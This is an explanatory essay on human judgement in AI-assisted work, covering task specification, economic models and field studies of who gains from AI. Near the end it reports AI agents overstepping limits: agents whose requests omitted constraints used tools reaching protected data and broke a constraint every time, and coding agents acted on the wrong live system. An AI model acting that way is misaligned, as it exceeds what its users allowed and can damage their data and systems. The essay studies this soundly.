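# Whether human judgement remains necessary in AI-assisted work: problem specification and why some users succeed more than others

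## What a person contributes when an AI does the work

AI systems can now write many of the programs, analyses and documents that people need at work, but some people get better results than others, even with the same system. Economists and computer scientists have tried to work out how much of the difference comes from the system and how much from the person, who may understand the problem better, state it more clearly or know more about handling AI. This is part of the broader question of whether such work still needs human judgement, and in what sense.

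The systems in question are language models, which take text as input and produce text, code or instructions to other software. A prompt is what a person writes to tell the model what to do. An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as files, search and code, with few or no instructions in between. Exchanges with a chatbot are often short and self-contained, whereas an agent can work alone for minutes or hours, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026). The prompt can be short. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 one paragraph asking for "the most impressive thing I can share with people" and, with no further feedback, got back a finished video with a twist ending.

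By late 2026 agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A common measure of this ability is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains in detail. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, pays professionals to do most of its test tasks, records how long they take, and gives agents the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating an agent's chance of success to the human working time. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the strongest models now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

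People who aren't programmers now use agents to write software too. More than a quarter of what OpenAI's business staff did with Codex, the company's agent, was engineering or coding.

### The four parts of a task

Suppose an accountant who cannot code asks an agent for a script that reconciles her firm's accounts at month end. Reconciling accounts means comparing the firm's ledger, its own record of payments, with the bank's record and explaining every difference. The accountant comes from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), where she has never used Python but knows which rules the script must enforce and catches the case it gets wrong. The further details below are illustrative.

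The work has four parts. Problem framing means choosing which problem to solve and in what terms, before anyone writes down a requirement. Specification means stating the requirements, limits and context that separate an acceptable result from an unacceptable one. Execution means carrying out the specified task. Verification means checking whether the result meets the requirements, including unstated ones. People rarely go through these in order, because a failed check often reveals a missing requirement and sometimes shows that they chose the wrong problem.

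"Reconcile the accounts" could mean producing a report in which the two sides balance, or a short list of payments that somebody has to explain. It could also mean catching invoices that the firm has paid twice, which needs a different script. The accountant knows that her finance director wants a list by the second working day of the month, and that the auditors ask for a reason beside every open item. She also knows that much of the mismatch comes from the sales office entering refunds late. A script would find those gaps faster every month but wouldn't fix their cause, so perhaps the better project is to change how the sales office works. None of this framing appears in the files she gives the agent.

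Once she has settled on the list, she has to specify what counts as a match. The card processor pays in each day's sales as one sum, minus its fee, while the ledger lists each sale separately, before the fee, so a rule that looks for equal amounts will miss nearly all the card sales. One supplier charges the same sum every week, so the script cannot tell its payments apart by amount alone. She will ignore differences under a pound. The script may suggest corrections but must never enter them in the ledger. If her prompt leaves these points out, the agent has to guess them. Researchers call such a request underspecified.

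The user contributes least to execution. The agent picks the programming language, reads the files, writes the code to match the records, runs it and fixes what breaks. It can usually resolve ambiguities without her help too. For example, it can tell whether 03/04 in the bank's data means 3 April or 4 March by finding 25/04 further down the column, which shows that the day comes first.

The script runs without errors, and the two balances agree after allowing for the differences it lists. That would satisfy most people who had never done the job by hand. The accountant sees a dozen supplier payments on the list, all dated 31 March and marked as missing from the bank. She knows that the firm sent them on the last day of the month and the bank cleared them in early April. Because the script compares March with March and April with April, it will wrongly flag each payment twice, once in each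 month. She also looks for a bank charge of £240 from 9 March, which she is disputing. It isn't on the list, so the script has probably matched it with something else.

Less of this knowledge is unique to the accountant than it might seem. Bookkeeping textbooks cover payments that straddle a month end, so a capable model may well allow for them without being told. The processor's fee is in a contract that the agent could read if someone gave it the file. But nobody has written down the habits of the sales office. And the one-pound tolerance has no right answer until she or her director settles on it, though an agent could ask or make a decent guess from last year's reconciliations. Better general knowledge and wider access to documents would reduce her advantage much faster on some of these points than on others.

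The four parts also help in interpreting claims about what agents can do. METR designed the tasks behind its established time-horizon figures to be self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can check. The test designers had therefore done the framing, the specification and much of the verification before any agent started, which left mostly execution. METR compares its figures to what a new hire or freelance contractor could do, as opposed to someone who already knows the project.

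Results on ordinary work are lower. Agents completed 46% of the research tasks OpenAI's staff delegated to them that would take a person two to four hours, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the company's internal data with task lengths extrapolated from benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times as long as those in the internal data. Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks that favour cut-and-dried tasks. The size of the gap is uncertain because it depends on an extrapolation. Missing context is also unlikely to explain the whole shortfall, and part of it may be poor execution. The agents at OpenAI did far better at some kinds of work than at others, succeeding at 79% of checks on training runs, as Udinmwen notes, but failing at 75% of complex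 coding tasks involving inference (running trained models).

### Judgement, knowledge, effort and skill

Judgement means framing (deciding what is worth doing), specification (deciding what counts as a good result) and verification (deciding whether a result meets that standard). It does not include execution. Anthropic's researchers similarly distinguish planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) from execution decisions (which files to change, which commands to run). In the sessions they studied, users made most of the planning decisions and the agent made most of the execution decisions. The choice of approach is harder to classify, because a choice that looks technical can have practical consequences. For example, if an accountant's tool is built as a script rather than a spreadsheet, nobody else in the office may be able to run it when the accountant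 is on holiday.

Judgement draws on knowledge but is distinct from it. The accountant knows what the card processor charges. She judges that the report should show each fee on its own line because the auditors will ask, and a colleague with the same facts might decide otherwise and regret it. Judgement is also distinct from effort. She could spend an evening checking all 4,000 matches, but ten minutes on the payments dated the 31st might well find more errors. The example also separates judgement from execution skill, because she can't code in Python and so must contribute to the script in some other way.

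Some economists use "judgement" more narrowly. In *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) follow decision theory in separating prediction, which assigns probabilities to outcomes, from judgement, which assigns values to consequences. For an unmatched payment, prediction means estimating how likely it is to be a duplicate, and judgement means deciding how much worse it would be to miss a duplicate than to bother a supplier unnecessarily. Verification, which counts as judgement in the broader sense, involves some of both.

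### Three senses of "necessary"

Someone who calls human judgement necessary may mean that there is no acceptable result without it. That is a strong claim, and a fairly easy one to test. The test uses the AI-alone baseline: the result the same AI reaches on the same task with no person involved after the request. If the agent returns a sound reconciliation script while the accountant is at lunch, then her judgement after the request was not necessary for that script. (A firm that closes its books twelve times a year will also want to know how often the agent manages it.)

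A weaker claim is that human judgement makes results better on average. One acceptable result from the AI alone can't show whether this is true. Testing it requires comparing the AI alone with the AI and a person over many tasks, and counting the cases where the person made the result worse. An accountant who fixes the twelve month-end payments but then overrules twenty correct matches may leave the books worse than the script did.

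The word can also express a claim about authority, that a person must decide because the aims are that person's. Suppose the accountant's firm prefers a slow, cautious close to a fast one. A higher score on a general accounting test would not show that the firm was mistaken, because the preference is part of what makes a result good for that firm. A person with this authority does not have to make every choice directly. Mollick left almost everything about the video to Fable, but the decisions to delegate and to publish were Mollick's.

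Evidence for one of these claims does not establish another. If the AI alone scores 90 where 85 is good enough, a person who raises the score to 95 has improved the result but was not needed to reach an acceptable one. Similarly, a firm has the right to set its own tolerance for error, but it may set that tolerance unwisely.

Real evidence often doesn't show why people are still involved. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI states that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy its systems. Agents may be unable to do this acceptably, or they may be able to but do it worse than people, or OpenAI may want people to make these decisions however well agents could. The practice would look the same from outside in all three cases. OpenAI also found that over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human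 intervention. The other successful tasks had none, so they didn't need it. It is unclear how much intervention helped in the rest, because OpenAI does not report rerunning the same tasks without it, and people probably step in more often when the work is hard.

An AI's failure when it works alone also doesn't show whether it lacked judgement. Epoch AI, a research group, sets models tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and grades the results by the standards it expects of human work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models averaged 65% in October 2026. The following month, Hong (2026) tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, including the two in the title, and none met the employee standard. Such failures can have different causes. A bad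 chart, for example, can come from a poor choice of what to plot, which is a failure of judgement, or from clumsy drawing.

The AI-alone baseline, in which no person is involved after the request, also includes the contribution of whoever wrote the request. If the accountant writes two pages of rules and then leaves the agent to work, the baseline already contains most of her framing and specification. Comparing it with the version she supervised would measure only her later corrections and checks. To measure what the two pages contributed, an experimenter would have to vary the request, for instance by giving the same agent one line from somebody who has never closed a set of books.

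### Complements and substitutes

A tool complements a skill if it raises the skill's value, and substitutes for the skill if it lowers that value. For the accountant, the agent substitutes for the ability to write Python, which she would otherwise have had to learn or hire someone for. It may well complement her grasp of reconciliation, which she can now use to produce working software. Agrawal and colleagues expect AI to have a similar effect across the economy, replacing human prediction while augmenting people who are better at picking out promising suggestions. Which skills AI complements can change. Anthropic's researchers write that if subject expertise starts to give users a smaller advantage, that would suggest models are beginning to supply the judgement that users now bring.

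## Judgement as an economic input, and why AI narrows some skill gaps and widens others

The value of a person's judgement depends partly on how much judgement the AI leaves to them. Economists have modelled this relationship formally, and several field experiments have measured who gains from AI tools, with mixed results. AI mostly helped weaker staff in customer support, but it left weaker small-business owners in Kenya worse off.

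### Working out what an outcome is worth

The distinction between prediction and judgement dates from a time when AI mostly classified images and flagged suspicious payments. In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) treat finding out how much one values each consequence as work that takes time and effort, whereas standard decision theory assumes people already know.

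Their example is a bank that must approve or refuse a card payment without knowing whether it is fraudulent. Suppose, for illustration, that a £100 payment has a 2% chance of being fraudulent. Approving it costs the bank £2 on average. Refusing it will annoy an honest customer 98 times in 100. If each annoyed customer costs the bank £1, refusing costs 98p on average, and the bank should refuse. If each costs £5, because some of them take their money elsewhere, refusing costs £4.90 on average, and the bank should approve. Predicting fraud more accurately would not help the bank work out whether the figure is £1 or £5.

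When prediction becomes easier, judgement can become more worthwhile. A bank that can't tell which payments are risky has to treat them all alike. Once software sorts payments by risk, the bank has to decide how much risk to accept, and perhaps to accept a different amount for a tank of petrol than for a gold watch. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that prediction and judgement are complements as long as judgement isn't too difficult.

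When software takes over prediction, the person who used to predict need not be the one who makes the judgement. In radiology, software might report that a liver mass has a 66.6% chance of being benign and a 33.3% chance of being malignant. Somebody still has to weigh the harm of an unnecessary biopsy against that of a missed cancer, but Agrawal and colleagues leave open whether that should be the radiologist, another doctor later in the patient's care or someone in a new kind of job.

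They do assume that it will be a human being, but this is a premise of the theory, not one of its results. Beyond simple experiments in closed settings, they wrote, there was "no current way for an AI to impute a utility function" that people hold. A language model trained on thousands of complaints to banks may now be able to estimate that £1 or £5 decently, in which case part of what they called judgement becomes prediction.

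### The chance of spotting the next improvement

*The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) applies the idea to work that people improve step by step, such as a design or a report. Workers in its model differ in implementation skill, which determines how much their effort achieves when they carry out an improvement, and in two kinds of judgement. Opportunity judgement is the chance, g, that a worker spots something worth improving next. Payoff judgement is knowing which action suits a given situation, as when a doctor who has a diagnosis knows which treatment to give.

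Implementation skill is roughly what execution requires. Opportunity judgement includes some framing and some verification. When the accountant realises that the report needs a column for the card processor's fees, or that a disputed charge is missing from the list, she has found a next step that someone else might have missed.

In the simplest version of the model, the worker looks for an improvement in each round. With probability g, the worker finds one and carries it out, gaining M, the value of the improvement minus the cost of the effort. The worker then looks for another, and stops the first time they find nothing.

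Let V be the expected value of the whole process. With probability g, the worker gains M and is then back where the process began, with an expected V still to come. With probability 1 − g, the worker gains nothing more. So

V = g(M + V)

Collecting the V terms gives V(1 − g) = gM, and therefore

V = gM / (1 − g)

A worker makes g/(1 − g) improvements on average before running out of ideas. This number rises steeply as g approaches 1. The average is one improvement when g = 0.5, four when g = 0.8, and nine when g = 0.9.

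Suppose two workers both gain M = 1 from each improvement, but one has g = 0.5 and the other has g = 0.8. Without a tool, the first produces 1 and the second produces 4. A tool's effect on this gap depends on which part of the formula it changes.

| What the tool does | Worker starting at g = 0.5 | Worker starting at g = 0.8 | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no tool) | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
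| Doubles M | 2 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Doubles M and adds 0.1 to each worker's g | 3 | 18 | 15 | 6 |
| Doubles M and lifts both workers to g = 0.9 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 1 |

A tool that only makes execution cheaper or better doubles the difference between the two workers' output and leaves the ratio at four to one. Agrawal and colleagues prove that, in general, workers who see more opportunities gain more from such a tool. But the proof holds g fixed. If the tool also suggests next steps well enough to bring both workers to 0.9, both produce 18 and the better judge loses the whole advantage. So the claim that AI makes judgement more valuable holds only if the AI does not supply the judgement itself.

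A little help with judgement can instead widen the gap between workers. If the tool adds 0.1 to each worker's g, the better judge pulls much further ahead, because halving an already small chance of getting stuck keeps the process going far longer. The gap closes only if the tool gives the most help to the workers who are worst at spotting improvements. If the tool makes all the suggestions, neither worker's ability to spot improvements adds anything, and the firm might get 18 without either of them.

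Agrawal and colleagues recognise that g may change. In a footnote, they consider a tool that improves opportunity judgement directly, but they remark only that people might then put in more total effort. In their introduction, they describe generative AI as providing "aspects of both types of judgment". But neither type changes with the tool in their formal results.

They cite an older case from scientific research to support the idea that better tools favour people who spot opportunities. Microsoft's Kinect, a video game device, gave researchers ready-made machine vision. Teodoridis (2018) found that specialists in machine vision then published less, while generalists who could see new uses for the device benefited. A Kinect can't propose a research project, so it fits the fixed-g assumption much better than a language model does.

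The same assumption implies that better tools may make full automation less attractive. Agrawal and colleagues suppose that a fully automated system works with judgement that somebody fixed in advance, and that this amounts to some fraction of what a person would bring to the case at hand. Even a small shortfall greatly reduces output. A system with 90% of the better worker's g has g = 0.72, and makes about 2.6 improvements where that worker makes four. Better tools make the person more productive but leave the system's judgement unchanged. The argument suits software that follows pre-programmed rules, but it suits agents less well because an agent can change its plan when a test fails or a file contains something odd, and a better language model will probably have better judgement as well as better execution.

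### Why payoff judgement can lose value

Payoff judgement has value only when the execution has succeeded. Someone who knows what to do with a good market analysis gains nothing from that knowledge if the analysis is wrong. A tool therefore makes payoff judgement more valuable only if it makes success more likely.

A useful tool can benefit people with poorer judgement more than people with better judgement, because people try less hard when they have it. If they reduce their effort enough, they can succeed less often than before and still be better off. Suppose a successful analysis is worth 10 to someone who can make full use of it. Without AI, workers succeed 80% of the time and spend effort worth 3. With AI, they skim the draft, succeed 70% of the time and spend effort worth only 1. A worker who can use every success nets 5 without the tool and 6 with it, a gain of 1. A worker with poorer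 judgement, who can use only four successes in five, nets 3.4 without it and 4.6 with it, a gain of 1.2.

Agrawal and colleagues show that this cannot happen in their medical example, where the AI's contribution to the diagnosis always outweighs the doctor's reduced effort. In the formula they use to study wages, the two effects cancel exactly. Their general model allows either effect to be larger, so we can't tell from theory alone whether AI complements this sort of judgement.

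### A gap that closes and then reopens

Assuming people earn what they produce, the model also predicts how AI affects pay gaps. AI helps people who are bad at execution the most, so at first it narrows the gap. Once AI does most of the execution, the remaining differences come from how many opportunities people see. People who see more opportunities gain more from each further improvement in AI, so the gap then widens.

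For example, an experienced worker might make an average of 1.5 improvements (g = 0.6) and gain 4 from each, while a novice makes an average of 1 (g = 0.5) and gains 1 from each. They produce 6 and 1. A tool that raises the novice's execution to the experienced worker's level changes their output to 6 and 4, so the difference falls from 5 to 2. A much better tool that lets both gain 20 from each improvement changes their output to 30 and 20, so the difference rises to 10.

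The ratio goes from 6 to 1.5 and stays there, so anyone testing the prediction has to choose a measure in advance. Agrawal and colleagues prove their result for the variance of wages, which reflects absolute differences, and they point out that relative inequality can fall while the variance rises. The initial fall also requires differences in execution to be large relative to differences in opportunity judgement. If everyone executes equally well, better tools widen the gap from the start.

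Agrawal and colleagues suggest that computers, which raised inequality, had already reached the second phase, and that the early studies of AI captured the first. This is plausible but hard to refute, because someone who accepts the model can attribute narrower skill gaps to the first phase, and wider gaps either to the second phase or to judgement mattering more in that line of work. To test the explanation better, researchers would have to measure the different skills separately, and Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that hardly anyone has.

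### Customer support

The best-known evidence that AI narrows skill gaps comes from customer support. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 people who answered technical questions by chat for a large American business-software company. An assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, followed each chat and suggested replies, which the staff could use, edit or ignore. The company introduced it mainly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21. People in the same team and office got it at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those who did not yet have it.

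Staff with the assistant resolved 15% more issues an hour, or about 0.3 more on a base of nearly two. (Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported 14% in their 2023 draft.) The researchers ranked staff by their speed, resolution rate and customer satisfaction before the assistant arrived. With the assistant, the bottom fifth resolved 36% more issues an hour. The top fifth resolved no more than before, and their resolution rates and satisfaction scores slipped slightly. Staff with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as those with more than six months' experience and no assistant.

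Much of the judgement that the weaker staff lacked came from their best colleagues, through the assistant. The firm that built it trained it on past chats labelled by outcome and gave extra weight to top performers' chats. Brynjolfsson and colleagues explain that top performers often ask more questions before offering a solution, to avoid solving the wrong problem. The training was meant to pass on habits such as knowing when to ask, which is closer to framing a problem than to executing a solution.

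Agrawal and colleagues nevertheless group this study with those in which AI replaces implementation skill. It fits at least as well in the last row of the table, where the tool gives everyone nearly the same chance of finding the right next step. But the assistant also wrote much of the text, and the study can't separate that contribution from its help in finding the next step.

Some staff seem to have learned from the assistant. Technical faults occasionally cut off its suggestions, and people who had used it for several months still finished chats faster during these outages than they had before they got it. The effect was clearest among those who had followed the suggestions closely. Outages were rare, so the estimates are noisy.

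The drop in quality among the best staff seems to be a case of people making less effort. Like everyone else, they increasingly followed the assistant's suggestions over the months, even though the suggestions made their own chats slightly worse. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think these workers may have chosen the quicker and less tiring option. This could matter later because the firm uses its top performers' chats to train the next version of the assistant.

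*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports much the same pattern from a randomised experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company. Alibaba gave some of the staff who handle refunds, exchanges and other after-sales problems by chat an assistant that diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution. On average, chats became shorter and customers gave higher ratings. But customers came back with the same problem within three days about as often as before, so they may have liked the service more without getting better answers.

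Customer ratings rose most for the staff who had been rated lowest beforehand. Ratings fell for the top fifth, and their customers returned more often with the same problem. The tendency of people to fall back after doing unusually well cannot explain this result, because it would affect the control group equally.

Poor judgement may not explain it either. Alibaba's staff handle several chats at once, and top performers who used the assistant spent longer away from each chat and answered more slowly. Ni and colleagues suspect the tool disrupted a way of working that had served these staff well. Their paper dates from November 2026, but Alibaba developed the assistant in 2023, so the results concern models of roughly that age.

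### Work in which the user has to sort good from bad

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) found that AI narrowed the skill gap on some tasks and worsened performance on others. The experiment involved 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom had access to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. One set of tasks, inventing and marketing a new shoe, suited the model well. Consultants who had scored below average on an earlier exercise improved on their own scores by 43%, and those above average by 17%. Chance probably accounts for part of that difference, because people who do badly on one exercise tend to do better on the next, with or without AI.

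The researchers had also chosen a business case that GPT-4 was likely to get wrong. On that task, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than consultants without it.

In both parts of the experiment, the researchers had already framed the problem and set the standard. In the shoe task, GPT-4 could supply most of what remained, so differences in skill between consultants mattered less. In the business case, the consultant had to notice that a fluent answer was wrong, because nobody else was in a position to. This fits the idea that AI narrows skill gaps when it supplies the judgement and not otherwise. To test that properly, we would need to know whether the stronger consultants noticed the error more often, which the average loss of 19 points doesn't show.

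The Kenyan experiment comes closer to showing the effect of judgement. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues randomly gave some small business owners an adviser based on GPT-4 and tracked their revenues and profits. According to the researchers' article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the experiment involved 640 owners and ran from May to November 2023. Half could ask the adviser any business question over WhatsApp, and the other half received an online training guide. Four in five had never used generative AI.

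Access to the adviser had no detectable effect on average. In the published version, Otis and colleagues report that it made owners whose businesses had been in the lower half beforehand do nearly 10% worse (about 8% in an earlier version), while those in the upper half "may have benefited by over 15%". The phrase "may have" suggests that they are less sure of the gain than of the loss, although they also report a clear difference between the two groups.

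Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. Everyone got a mix of generic suggestions, such as lowering prices or advertising more, and ideas that suited their business. The weaker owners tended to cut prices and spend more on advertising, and often didn't win enough new customers to cover the cost. Among the stronger owners, a cybercafé owner began renting out gaming accessories, and a car wash owner started selling cold drinks to waiting customers.

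In the terms of the economic model, the adviser offered opportunities to every owner and left them to judge the payoffs. That describes what happened well, but differences in judgement may not fully explain the results. Otis and colleagues sorted owners by how well their businesses had done, and thriving businesses also have more cash to try things with. A car wash needs a queue before it can sell drinks to waiting customers, and an owner with few customers may have cut prices because nothing more specific was available.

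The model also doesn't explain the losses. Agrawal and colleagues assume that workers know what the tool does for them and adjust their effort accordingly, so the tool leaves nobody worse off. This can explain a top performer in customer support who lets quality slip to save effort. It can't explain an owner who loses money by cutting prices on bad advice, because the owner saved no effort and only trusted the wrong suggestion. To cover such cases, the model would have to include people's ability to judge the tool itself.

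### Does judgement explain the split?

One possible explanation for these results is that AI narrows a skill gap when it supplies the judgement that weaker performers lack, and widens it when they have to supply it themselves. But this explanation came after the results, and it is flexible enough to fit many other results.

A study of university debaters by Roldán-Monés (2024) shows how flexibly skills can be labelled as implementation or judgement. Agrawal and colleagues cite it as rare evidence on different skills within one task. Some debaters, chosen at random, got an AI tool, which helped the weaker ones make their arguments clearer and helped the stronger ones with credibility, rhetoric, refutation and the quality of their arguments. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that clarity reflects implementation and that the other qualities reflect judgement. But a speaker makes a speech clear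 partly by judging what to leave out, and rhetoric is partly delivery, so someone could have swapped the labels if the results had been reversed.

It would help to classify tasks before looking at who gained, and *AI and jobs*, a review of the evidence by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), did something like this. It rated each task on how much knowledge it required, how unclear its goal was, how much it depended on other tasks and how much context it needed, and counted a task as complex if it rated high on at least three. Novices tended to gain more on simple tasks. For complex tasks, studies differed on whether weaker or stronger workers gained more. Unclear goals and the need for context are among the main reasons a task calls for judgement, so the review gives the explanation some support, but it doesn't show that complexity reliably reverses the pattern.

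Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that more than 70% of the experiments they reviewed used simple tasks, so the general impression that AI narrows skill gaps may owe a lot to which tasks were convenient to test. They also warn that some of the narrowing may come from "passive pasting", in which workers hand in the AI's output unchanged. If everyone hands in the same text, the gap in their results closes however much they differ in knowledge or judgement. Only a comparison with what the AI produces alone would show whether any of them had contributed anything.

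Whether AI narrows or widens skill gaps may also depend on whether it can work by itself. Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, model firms in which less knowledgeable people do routine work and pass the problems they can't solve to more knowledgeable colleagues. An AI that can only give advice helps the less knowledgeable most, because it solves their hard problems cheaply and doesn't compete for their routine work. An AI that can also do the routine work helps the most knowledgeable most, because they can apply their expertise to far more of it at low cost. The least knowledgeable lose out if such an AI knows no more than the routine workers, but they gain too if it knows as much as the experts.

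Ide and Talamàs argue that this reconciles the conflicting evidence. The AI only advised in both customer-support studies and in the Kenyan one, but their account fits only the customer-support studies, because the weaker owners in Kenya did worse with AI. However, they model an economy that has fully adjusted to AI, which a six-month experiment cannot show. For agents, which do the work themselves, their model, like the later phase in *Bicycles*, points to a larger advantage for people who bring more to the task.

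An experiment could separate some of these explanations. Researchers might measure business owners' judgement directly, for instance by asking them to rank suggestions for somebody else's shop. They could then give one group all of an AI adviser's suggestions, and another group only those that an experienced local consultant judged suitable. The shorter list should prevent most of the weaker owners' losses if they lacked judgement, but help them much less if they lacked cash or customers. A third group could get a list that a current model had filtered after reading the owner's accounts.

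The third group matters because the customer-support, consulting and Kenyan studies used AI systems from 2020 to 2023. A 2026 agent that had seen a struggling car wash's takings might not suggest a price cut. But Anthropic's study of coding sessions found that knowing the subject still gave people an advantage with much newer agents.

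## Specification: what a request leaves out and how the model fills the gap

People often confuse specification with wording. Two prompts differ in specification if some result would satisfy one but not the other. Otherwise, they differ only in wording. "List the unmatched payments" and "Please list the unmatched payments" differ only in wording. "List the unmatched payments over £1" differs from both in specification, because it rules out a list that includes a 40p payment.

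Problem framing comes before specification. If the accountant's finance director needs a short list of payments to chase, specifying every column heading of a balanced report won't help, because the report is the wrong document.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, define underspecification as "the omission of essential requirements in a prompt", which leaves several valid but inconsistent behaviours possible. Every request leaves things out, but only essential omissions count. The accountant doesn't care what the script calls its variables, so she doesn't need to specify their names. Whether a request is underspecified therefore depends on who sent it. The same sentence might be complete for an accountant who would accept any tidy list, but not for one whose auditors want a reason beside every item.

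### How a default replaces a missing requirement

If an agent doesn't find a missing requirement elsewhere or ask about it, it uses a default, which is whatever the model tends to do when its context doesn't indicate otherwise. The default may happen to be what the person wanted. If it isn't, she may notice at once, or only much later, when the difference starts to matter.

Suppose the accountant wants the script to stop if the bank's file is incomplete, but doesn't say so. By default, the script processes whatever it receives. Every file from January to July is complete, so for seven months the script does what she wants. In August the download breaks off on the 19th, and the script reports every later payment as missing from the bank. Testing it on January's file would not have revealed the problem.

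In *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to build a database with an "8 GB memory budget". Its first working version used all 8 GB before it had handled any requests and ran out of memory in the first 30 seconds of testing. The researchers had assumed that any reasonable design would leave some memory free. When they added a line about headroom to the specification, the same agent produced a system that left roughly 15% free.

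### Five unstated requirements

Small gaps add up quickly, as an invented example shows. Suppose the accountant has five requirements that she doesn't state. The script should ignore differences under a pound, show card fees on their own line, allow for payments that straddle the month end, leave space for a reason beside each open item, and never write to the ledger. The model has an 80% chance of guessing each one correctly, and the guesses are independent.

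The chance that it meets all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If she states three and the model follows them, it has only two left to guess, and the chance rises to 0.8², or 64%. A model that guesses correctly 95% of the time meets all five in about 77% of attempts with none stated and about 90% with three stated. Stating three requirements therefore raises the chance by 31 percentage points with the first model but only 13 with the second.

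Specification matters, though less as defaults improve. But people also give better models bigger jobs, which can leave more requirements unstated. With twenty unstated requirements, the model that is right about each one 95% of the time meets them all in 36% of attempts, hardly better than the weaker model managed with five.

The calculation treats all five requirements as equally easy to guess, which is unlikely. Suppose the model guesses four correctly 97.5% of the time, because any bookkeeping textbook covers them, and the fifth only 10% of the time, because it is specific to this firm. The average is still 80%, but the chance of meeting all five falls to 9%. Stating only the fifth requirement raises that chance to 90%, while stating the other four raises it only to 10%. A user who knows which requirement the model is likely to miss can therefore get much better results than one who writes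 a longer prompt that leaves it out.

Wrong guesses may also cluster. A model that mistakes the purpose of the report might get three requirements wrong on one attempt and all five right on another. With the same 80% average, it would meet all five more than 33% of the time.

### How often models guess right

Yang and colleagues directly measured how well models guess requirements that a prompt leaves out. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Some came from published prompts, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, proposed others. They included a requirement only if at least one of three human reviewers considered it important. They then wrote prompts that each stated 10 of a task's 20 requirements, and checked how often three models met the stated and the unstated ones.

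Leaving a requirement out lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6% on average, but the effect varied widely. In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time, so stating it would have added almost nothing. In the worst case, the rate dropped by 93.1%. Some omissions seem to matter much more than others, as with the accountant's four textbook rules and one local habit.

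Models were good at guessing format requirements, such as opening with a summary, and reached the 98% mark on 70.7% of them. They reached it on only 22.9% of conditional requirements, which apply only in some situations. For example, a travel adviser should mention visas only to people going abroad. The August download is also conditional, and people are likely to forget such requirements too, because nothing on an ordinary day reminds people of them.

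Yang and colleagues also infer that developers often state requirements the model would have met anyway. Without being told, models met 65.2% of the requirements taken from published prompts, compared with 41.1% of requirements overall.

Learning a model's defaults helps only until the model changes. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and of Llama, Meta's model. After an update, the rate at which the model met a requirement fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. When the prompt didn't ask for skimmable text, GPT-4o's August 2024 version was 48% less likely than its May version to produce it.

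These models are old, and the tasks were short pieces of writing. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models as agents on 48 practical jobs, such as setting permissions on a folder or producing a sales report. They ran each model in four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and manages what it sees). For each job, they wrote one complete request and six others in which the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing, and scored the results of all seven against the complete one. The study included 20,160 runs.

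| What the request lacked | Finished the job | Finished it and kept to the constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 12.5% |
| Key context, such as which source to use | 21.0% | 19.4% |
| The constraints | 77.5% | 0.0% |

A missing goal usually stopped the work, so the user would have known that something was wrong. When constraints were missing, agents finished as often as before but broke at least one constraint every time.

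That zero is partly due to the study's design, because Huang and colleagues supplied tools that reached protected data or otherwise broke the rules, and then removed the sentences prohibiting their use. In ordinary work, a model would follow some unstated limits by default. Success rates for missing goals were also lower than they would be in real use, because nobody answered the agents' questions. Huang and colleagues estimate that replies would have raised success from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when the constraints were missing, since agents seldom asked about limits they had no reason to suspect.

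The experiment also shows that how well a model carries out complete instructions is a poor guide to how well it fills gaps. The two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, did best on the complete requests, but came fourth and fifth out of five when results were averaged over the six incomplete versions. So we can't assume that models' defaults improve as fast as their ability to carry out instructions.

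*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) examines requests that don't specify which system an agent should act on. The study varied the clarity of requests in 69 families of tasks that involve running live software, and kept the safe action the same throughout. Ambiguity about the target was the main reason agents acted on the wrong one. Cues about how much damage an action could do had little effect on their behaviour.

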